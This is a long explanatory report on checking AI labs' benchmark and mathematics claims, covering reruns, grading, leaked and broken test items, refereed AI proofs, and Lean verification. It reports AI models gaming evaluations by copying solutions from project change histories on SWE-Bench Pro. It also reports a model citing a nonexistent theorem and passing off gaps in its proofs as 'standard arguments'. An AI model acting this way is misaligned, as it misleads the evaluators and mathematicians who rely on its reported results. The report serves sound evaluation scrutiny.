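In some recent cases, outsiders got the same score as the lab or a higher one. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. A draft for journalists gave its score on ARC-AGI-3, a later test from ARC Prize, as 98.6%, and the published post eventually said 99.99%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that ARC Prize's own test gave 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold, but 63% with the benchmark's standard one. This confirms the near-perfect score, but only for the powerful scaffold. Even 63% was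 the best result of any publicly released model.

Other numbers in OpenAI's post changed after publication. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Noise of that size may be normal, but the changes moved Astra's reported lead over Fable 5.1 from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15.

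Independent results support OpenAI's claim that Astra is especially good at mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra set a record on an index of mathematics benchmarks, although Fable 5.1 remained ahead in software engineering.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Because DeepSeek had published the model's parameters, CAISI could run it on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's report suggested that the model was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. But on CAISI's nine benchmarks, including two held-out ones, the model was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages,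 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

CAISI's results confirm the GPQA score but qualify the impression that DeepSeek was two months behind. As a US agency, CAISI may have an interest in finding Chinese models inferior, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

CAISI reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Z.ai said the model was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. Three weeks later, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reported reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test. It agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test, so Z.ai's comparison with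 Anthropic's models needs qualifying.

This evaluation also shows how easily a rerun can go wrong. CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, scores on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower. A tester who left it out could have wrongly concluded that Z.ai had inflated its results.

Testers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had to decide how to score questions the model did not answer. Anthropic's safety filters blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI therefore published two scores on GPQA-Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but scored 56% and ranked 94th when they counted as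 wrong. Another testing firm, Artificial Analysis, included Opus 4.8's answers in its overall index, where Fable 5 ranked first. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in that index.

The higher score includes another model's answers, and the lower one counts refusals as wrong answers, so neither measures Fable 5's scientific ability alone. The refusals still matter to a chemist deciding whether to use the model.

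### Who graded the Remote Labor Index?

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. This benchmark consists of real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or producing an animated advertisement. The score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, created the index with Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives their result for the earlier Fable 5 as 15.8%. The 41.3% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 is a third-party result if Scale Labs' evaluators also graded that model, but a first-party result if Anthropic arranged the grading itself.

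The choice of grader can change a score a lot. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. It scored newer models far too high, giving 17.9% to GPT-5.5 and 18.8% to Opus 4.8, where human evaluators gave 6.3% and 8.3%. One reason is that a judge has to open the project files in professional software, which AI agents still do poorly. GPT-5.5, for instance, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that the picture didn't match it.

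Scores also depend on the budget and scaffold. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project because of its higher prices, and other models $50. It also had a second agent criticize the work so that the first could revise it, which improved the results. Comparing Fable 5.2's 41.3% with Fable 5's 15.8% therefore requires knowing the budget, scaffold, and grader. The claim is unsettled unless the Center for AI Safety or Scale Labs confirms the new score.

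## Do high benchmark scores show what the announcements say they show?

An outsider can reproduce a high score exactly and still find that it does not support the lab's conclusion. The lab may have compared its model with the wrong group of people, used faulty or leaked questions, or picked whichever of several versions happened to score highest. A model that answers correctly once may also fail on the next try.

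### GPT-4 and the bar exam

On March 14, 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the test US law graduates take to become lawyers, with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". In its technical report, OpenAI described its percentile estimates as conservative.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, used public exam data to check the percentile OpenAI had reported for GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI did not say how it had calculated its own. A chart from the February 2019 Illinois bar exam puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, but most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. On a July chart, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

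Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time test takers and among those who passed, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez also reran the multiple-choice part and got the same score as OpenAI, 158 out of 200. The essay score of 140 is less certain because of problems with the grading.

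GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but it beat about two-thirds of July test takers, not the nine-tenths OpenAI claimed, and its essays were about average. Martínez first posted the analysis on May 18, 2023, about two months after OpenAI's announcement. The researchers who had first examined GPT-4's performance rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* But their percentile depended on a chart dominated by people who had already failed the exam, so OpenAI's claim counts as qualified.

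These percentiles are out of date, because today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 and have solved open problems in mathematics. But labs still compare their models with people, and the result depends on which people. Costa recommends defining the human group and giving people and models the same tools and time. The bar exam comparison also involved unequal tools, because people take the exam without books, while GPT-4 had been trained on a huge amount of text.

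### Broken and leaked coding tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a problem that programmers had already fixed in an open-source project, and a model succeeds if its fix passes tests it can't see. Labs regularly reported scores when they launched models, as a measure of how well the models could do software engineering on their own. Over one six-month period, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%.

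OpenAI audited its own benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026). The audit covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the hidden tests required a detail missing from the task description. In one case, a correct fix failed unless it named a function "get_annotation".

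Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside information about the tasks would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best models were already close to that, and some had inside information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one task, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and gave roughly the right later version of the software for it.

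OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different labs about the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

Flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, so there is no simple way to correct the results. Eighteen months after the benchmark came out, OpenAI concluded that gains on it "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities". That conclusion qualifies the labs' recent claims of progress, including OpenAI's own.

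OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would use the new test too. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

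If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, which may explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

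OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI published the second audit in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore had an interest in how people saw the test. But the first audit also undercut OpenAI's own scores, and anyone can inspect the public tasks.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

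Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in January 2025. The organizers rejected questions that leading models could already answer (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). This made the test hard, but it also favored questions whose official answer was wrong.

Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The filter removes those 76 questions and leaves 19. It keeps almost all of the 5 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. About 21% of the remaining questions are then faulty, roughly four times the original share.

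In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used its own agent and outside experts to check 321 chemistry and biology questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers. In response, the benchmark's makers conducted their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

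In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole benchmark. They judged 668 questions sound as published, repaired 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Some repairs changed only the explanation of the answer, which does not affect a model's score. Seven models scored 8 to 12 points higher on the corrected version. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%.

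Labs that reported HLE scores had therefore understated what their models could do, though the size of the correction is less certain. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, although the Qwen model in their comparison gained no more than most of its rivals. They also used AI models to help check and repair the answers, so the new answers may be biased toward the ones models give.

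The original version remains in use, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* presented it in Nature in January 2026. A lab could therefore appear to make progress by switching from the original to the corrected version. The same model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 40.4% on the original and 48.2% on the corrected version.

### The best of 27 versions

Publishing only the best of several versions' scores overstates a model's ability even when the questions are sound, as in the earlier example of ten versions on GPQA-Diamond. A simpler case shows why. Suppose chance makes each of several equally good versions score either three points too high or three points too low. The better of two scores is too low only when both versions are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so on average it is 1.5 points too high. For *k* versions, the average error is

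3 × (1 − 2 × (1/2)^*k*)

which comes to 2.8 points for five versions.

Real errors usually follow a bell curve. If each score has a standard error *σ* and any two versions' errors have a correlation *ρ*, the best of 27 scores will be too high by about 2*σ*√(1 − *ρ*) on average. That is two standard errors if the errors are independent, and 1.3 if *ρ* is 0.56.

Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on LM Arena before one release and chose the best, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), as cited in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* Choosing the best of many versions could have made the rating too high even if Meta had released exactly the version it tested. This is separate from the problem that the experimental Llama 4 entry differed from the model people could download. The size of the error is unsettled and depends on how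 similar the versions were and whether the votes used to pick the winner also counted toward its published rating. New votes after the release would gradually correct the error.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* calculates how many versions of a model a developer would have to test without reporting them before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. It examines 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant even if its developer had tested only one version. Of the other three leads, one stops being significant if the developer tested three or more versions. The top model's lead remains significant with 13 to 17 versions under the paper's main assumptions, but not with 27.

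The paper does not conclude that any of these developers tested hidden versions, or that the higher-ranked models are no better than their neighbors. It also does not cover developers using their benchmark results to design the next version. Because it examined downloadable models on an older leaderboard, its figure of 391 out of 394 is not an estimate for frontier labs.

### Right once or right every time

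Most published scores are averages over single tries, so users can't tell from them whether a model will get the same task right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools.

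For each family, they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. This is a severe standard. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family has a single-try accuracy of 96%, but its score for that family is only 33%.

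The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If every answer had the same independent 97% chance of being right, the stricter score would be about 61%. The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image.

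Small differences in single-try accuracy became large ones on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. Refusals to answer explain 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall.

The 86% measures how these models perform on known weak spots, not how reliable they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of mostly older ones had failed it. Google also owns the test, and a Gemini model graded the answers. But OpenAI's models took the first two places, and Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged only 3% of them possibly correct.

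The results don't show that people are more dependable either. Four people tried one question from each family, and 90.8% of their answers were correct, even after the researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of the four could solve. If people's errors are independent, a person would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time. No one gave people the 16-answer test. The study does give reason for caution about inferring from a high single-try score that a model can do a task unsupervised.

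### Do flawed benchmarks still rank models correctly?

A flawed benchmark may still rank models correctly, since every model faces the same bad questions. Two corrected benchmarks provide some evidence for this. The order of the seven models stayed the same when Zhai and colleagues corrected HLE, and the ranking on FrontierMath changed little after Epoch AI fixed the benchmark's errors.

Different benchmarks also rank models in largely the same order. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 2026. For the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A single underlying factor accounted for most of the variation the benchmarks shared.

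But about half of the variation in that factor is associated with release date. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so almost any benchmark can distinguish a 2026 model from a 2024 one. Announcements usually claim a lead over rivals released in the same few months, which is harder to establish. The evidence for such leads is much weaker, as the 391 unsupported leads on the Open LLM Leaderboard suggest. On the HLE questions that Zhai and colleagues corrected, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first and Gemini 3 Pro dropped from second to third. The new gaps are only a few points, so these changes may be partly due to chance.

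Leaked questions are a bigger threat to rankings than wrong answers, because they don't affect all models equally. OpenAI found that models that had seen SWE-bench Verified problems in training were more likely to solve them. A model trained on more of the fixes could therefore rank above a better one.

A correct ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are. Claude Opus 4.5 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.1 points on the original HLE but by 2.4 on the corrected version. A company deciding whether to pay more for the higher-ranked model needs to know how large the lead is. And ranking models against each other could not have shown whether GPT-4 belonged in the top tenth of law graduates.

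A benchmark's name can suggest more than its scores support. Four of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's study are proxies for paid professional work or work with software tools. If these four measured a distinct ability, their scores should move together in a way that the other eight don't explain, but Zhu found no such pattern. A statistical model with several factors predicted the four scores slightly better than a single general index did, but it had the same advantage for the other benchmarks, and with some prediction methods the single index did better. The study includes no data on actual work, so it can't show whether a high score means an AI model will be useful in an office. Zhu also cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of which came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

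## How often do AI-written proofs pass review by mathematicians?

The pass rate depends heavily on the problems and the AI system. In an October 2026 test with blind refereeing, the best system solved nine of ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved, and the worst solved none. But when Google DeepMind ran a system on 700 problems listed as open, mathematicians judged more than two-thirds of the candidate proofs wrong.

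### Who graded the Olympiad proofs?

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year. Google DeepMind announced the same score for its Gemini Deep Think model two days later.

The contest's own graders marked DeepMind's proofs, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the score as officially certified. OpenAI instead recruited three former Olympiad medalists, who graded each proof separately and then agreed on a score. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) calls the result "gold medal-level performance", a phrase that does not claim an actual medal.

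The choice of graders matters because losing one point would have meant a silver medal score instead of gold. DeepMind's score had already been confirmed when it was announced. OpenAI's exact score is unsettled because OpenAI chose its own graders, but it posted the proofs online, so anyone can check them for mistakes.

### From 700 open problems to 13 results

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems, is unusual in reporting how many candidate proofs failed at each stage. It covered roughly all the open problems on Thomas Bloom's website, which listed 685 on October 31, 2025, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). The team used Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

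Aletheia's own checks left 212 candidates for people to grade. The graders set 12 aside as ambiguous, for instance because the question was too open-ended to have a definite answer. They judged 137 of the other 200 (68.5%) fundamentally wrong. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those answered a version of the problem that Erdős could not have intended, often a trivial one.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the 700 problems |
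|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Candidates that passed Aletheia's checks | 212 | 30% |
| Candidates with a clear verdict | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Seemingly new | 5 | 0.7% |

The other eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits Aletheia with four new solutions, not five, so someone may have found an earlier solution to one of them. The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

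Aletheia produced useful answers to 13 of the 700 open problems it was given from this list, so a mathematician who poses one can expect a 1.9% success rate. For a referee who receives one of its 200 candidate proofs, the rate is 6.5%. These are first-party figures because DeepMind's team organized the grading, but a lab has little reason to exaggerate how often its own system is wrong.

### Ten unpublished problems

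First Proof, the project behind the February 2026 challenge, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the organizers know a proof exists. For the first ten problems, they did not enforce any rules or grade the results.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on February 14 and believed its proof for problem 2 was probably correct. Six days later, after comments from First Proof and other mathematicians, OpenAI said it believed the proof was wrong. It still gave its attempts at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 "a high chance of being correct". Those five claims were still unsettled because they rested on informal feedback from experts.

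OpenAI's staff also helped the model, sometimes suggesting that it retry strategies that had looked promising and asking for clearer explanations after experts had commented. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI disclosed all this and acknowledged that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organizers ran the systems themselves, giving each one 24 hours to answer ten problems with no human help. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the solutions, much as they would for a journal (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three experts read each solution, which the editors had labelled with a random animal name to hide which system wrote it. The editors then used the referees' reports to choose one of four verdicts. A proof with a gap could pass with "minor revisions" only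 if a referee was sure that a specialist could fix the gap without anyone having to check the fix.

One of the systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times to write and check a proof.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
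| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

If the first two verdicts count as passes, 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because errors on OpenAI's servers prevented it from answering problem 6. Its main component, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved that problem on its own, which is probably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Technical faults may also have lowered Momus's score, since its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

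ProofCouncil's six passes in ten have a 95% interval from 31% to 83%, so the sample is too small to show that it was better than the two systems with five passes. The organizers tried the candidate problems on several models and excluded any that a model solved, which lowered the pass rate. But every problem used had a known proof of at most eight pages, which probably made them easier than most open problems.

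### What the referees found wrong

Nineteen solutions were bad enough for the editors to reject, but at least five of them included a statement that they were incomplete. Flawed proofs that looked finished were more dangerous. On problem 5, about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced what it called a complete proof, but at the key step it cited a theorem as if it applied everywhere, when the theorem allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error.

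On problem 4, the same model attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. The invented statement was essentially what the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial. The referees saw a milder version of this in many solutions, which explained routine steps in great detail and then dismissed the hardest one as "standard arguments".

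ProofCouncil solved problem 5 by a different route from the human proof and proved a stronger intermediate result. A solution could pass even if a journal would have rejected it, because referees could not fail a correct, comprehensible proof for poor writing or missing citations. Three solutions to problem 2 passed even though they closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz without proper credit.

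*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that First Proof's rules excluded DeepMind's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos because the public could not use them. The results therefore can't confirm or refute claims about those models. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it uses for costs such as research funding for referees, but not to pay its editors. Blind refereeing limits what a donor could gain.

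### The October 2026 test

The third batch tested five systems on ten new problems, with about 30 more referees. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and a system built on the downloadable model Kimi K3 none. Each problem was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total, and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888.

Of the other two systems, MerLean produced four correct solutions and Anthropic's Siege produced three. MerLean was built mainly on GPT-6 Astra but did worse than Astra alone, so adding a harness doesn't always help.

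This time referees could give a wrong proof a negative score, while a blank answer scored zero. A mathematician who has to read the output is much better off with a blank answer than a convincing wrong proof. If a correct proof scored 1 and a wrong one −1, a system with probability *p* of being right would gain 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above one half. Siege left five of the ten problems blank, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). It solved three of the five it answered, or three of ten overall.

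First Proof says ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, this implies a June score of seven, one more than the referees passed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because the problems and the scoring had changed. ProofCouncil's nine out of ten has a 95% interval from 60% to 98%, which overlaps the June interval. The improvement is plausible, since the underlying models were newer, but ten problems are too few to measure it well.

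### The unit distance conjecture

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced: "An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry". Erdős had shown that *n* points in a suitably scaled square grid form at least

*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs exactly one unit apart, where *c* is a positive constant. The exponent falls toward 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of any arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements of more and more points with at least *n*^(1 + *ε*) pairs, for a fixed *ε* greater than zero.

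The proof treats points in the plane as complex numbers. Adding a number of absolute value 1 to a point gives a point exactly one unit away, so a set has many unit distances if many such additions lead from one of its points to another. Erdős's grid consists of numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these numbers with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, which contain far more numbers of absolute value 1.

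Someone had to read the proof to check this, because nobody could do it by drawing the points and counting. In the version that outside mathematicians wrote up, *ε* is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for *n*^*ε* to reach even 2.

OpenAI had faced a backlash over its October 2025 claims about GPT-5 and Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. When its model later produced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI asked outsiders to check it. One of them, Daniel Litt, knew the number theory involved and soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Litt and eight others including Alon and Bloom, then gave a complete proof in a few pages. This version is simpler and more general, and for example uses one prime number where the model had used several.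 It is stronger evidence than a referee's approval, because people who can rebuild an argument in a different form have understood why it works.

Some of the nine mathematicians checked the proof more closely than others. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background to assess it in detail, but that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Victor Wang remarked that a longer proof might have been harder to verify, because fewer people would have taken the time to check it.

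The disproof had been confirmed by the time OpenAI announced it. Alon and colleagues also report that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the writing. The model's written reasoning, which they discuss, supports this account, but outsiders did not rerun the unreleased model.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, cautioned against reading too much into the result. She believes that a similar group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did on the model's proof. Without the model, though, nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Wood also noted that the result does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She wrote that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

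### What undisclosed failures change

OpenAI said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" (quoted in eWeek), which could mean ten problems or several hundred. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

The unit distance conjecture is false regardless of how many other problems the model failed to solve, but that number matters for judging what the model can generally do. One success in ten attempts would suggest that mathematicians should try the model on their own problems, while one in a thousand would suggest that OpenAI was lucky or searched very widely. Litt observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from attempting whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

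Failures also affect how far to trust a proof that has had only a quick review. Suppose reviewers approve every valid proof and a fraction *e* of the invalid ones. If a fraction *v* of all the proofs they see are valid, the share of approved proofs that are valid is

*v* / (*v* + *e*(1 − *v*))

Suppose reviewers approve nearly all valid proofs and 2% of invalid ones. If half of the proofs they review are valid, about 98% of the approved proofs are valid. If only 2% are valid, the reviewers approve about as many invalid proofs as valid ones. A reader who sees only the approved proofs needs to know how many were rejected to tell these two cases apart. A more thorough check, such as the one for the unit distance proof, is so unlikely to approve an invalid proof that the number of rejected proofs hardly matters.

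Terence Tao maintains a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems. It includes some failures, such as cases in which DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for mathematical constructions by repeatedly modifying programs, did not match the best known constructions. Readers can use the wiki to look up individual claims, but they can't calculate a success rate from it, because labs and hobbyists don't have to report the problems on which their models made no progress.

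On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The manuscripts cover about 9% of those problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000.

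OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10, OpenAI had also repaired 14 proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The withdrawal rate was 0.4%, but mathematicians can't have read most of the manuscripts closely in four days. Complete Lean certificates covered 42% of the results, and the rest still needed human readers.

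A lab can also choose which problems count toward its success rate. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoided this by drawing 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, one per paper. They gave OpenAI's models up to three attempts at each, moving to a stronger model after a failure. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A second copy of the model that wrote each answer then reviewed it, and 84% of the answers passed. This left about 105 apparent solutions to the 200 conjectures, but no experts checked them.

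Human review could lower that number considerably. Some of the counterexamples, such as a graph with one point or a group with one element, only exploit careless wording and are cases the conjecture was probably never meant to cover. In the Gemini study, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers failed for a similar reason.

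## What does a computer-checked proof settle, and what does it leave open?

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the statement encoded in that proof is true. The check doesn't establish that the encoded statement matches the announced claim, or that the accompanying paper is correct. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the proof. In November 2026, mathematicians took about a day to confirm a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could yet explain.

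### What Lean checks

In Lean, a proof is an object that the kernel can inspect. A proof that A implies B, for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For a long theorem, programs called tactics assemble this object, and a person or an AI model decides which tactics to run. The kernel checks only whether the object obeys the rules of Lean's logic, so a proof that passes can be relied on even if an unreliable model produced it.

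Lean accepts a file with an unfinished step marked "sorry", though it gives a warning. The gap may be far from the theorem that depends on it. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an unfinished Lean version of a paper on sets of numbers with no three evenly spaced members. The Lean version of Lemma 7 matches the paper's, but it depends on something that contains a "sorry". A checker therefore has to trace everything a theorem depends on.

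An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A reviewer can catch this by having Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean's standard foundations have three axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and the third makes equivalent objects equal once they have been grouped into classes.

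A proof that passes these tests can still prove the wrong statement. For example, a translator may forget that in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and that dividing a number by zero also gives 0. The translated version of the theorem can then be trivial or false.

Changing the order of words like "every" and "some" can also change what a theorem means. Theorem 1 of the same paper requires a single constant that works for every set, but its Lean version allows a different constant for each set, which is much weaker. It is like the difference between "there is a height that nobody exceeds" and "for each person, there is a height that this person does not exceed". The second would be true even if people could grow without limit.

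Language models can help compare Lean statements with papers. Venturim and colleagues tested two models on 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems from three papers. GPT-6 Sol never reported a partial match as complete, but 17.9% of the items that Gemini 3.8 Flash reported as fully formalized were not. Only seven of the 98 really were, so these rates are based on few cases.

A reader still has to compare the theorem with the advertised achievement, which Lean can't do either.

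### Bugs in the checker

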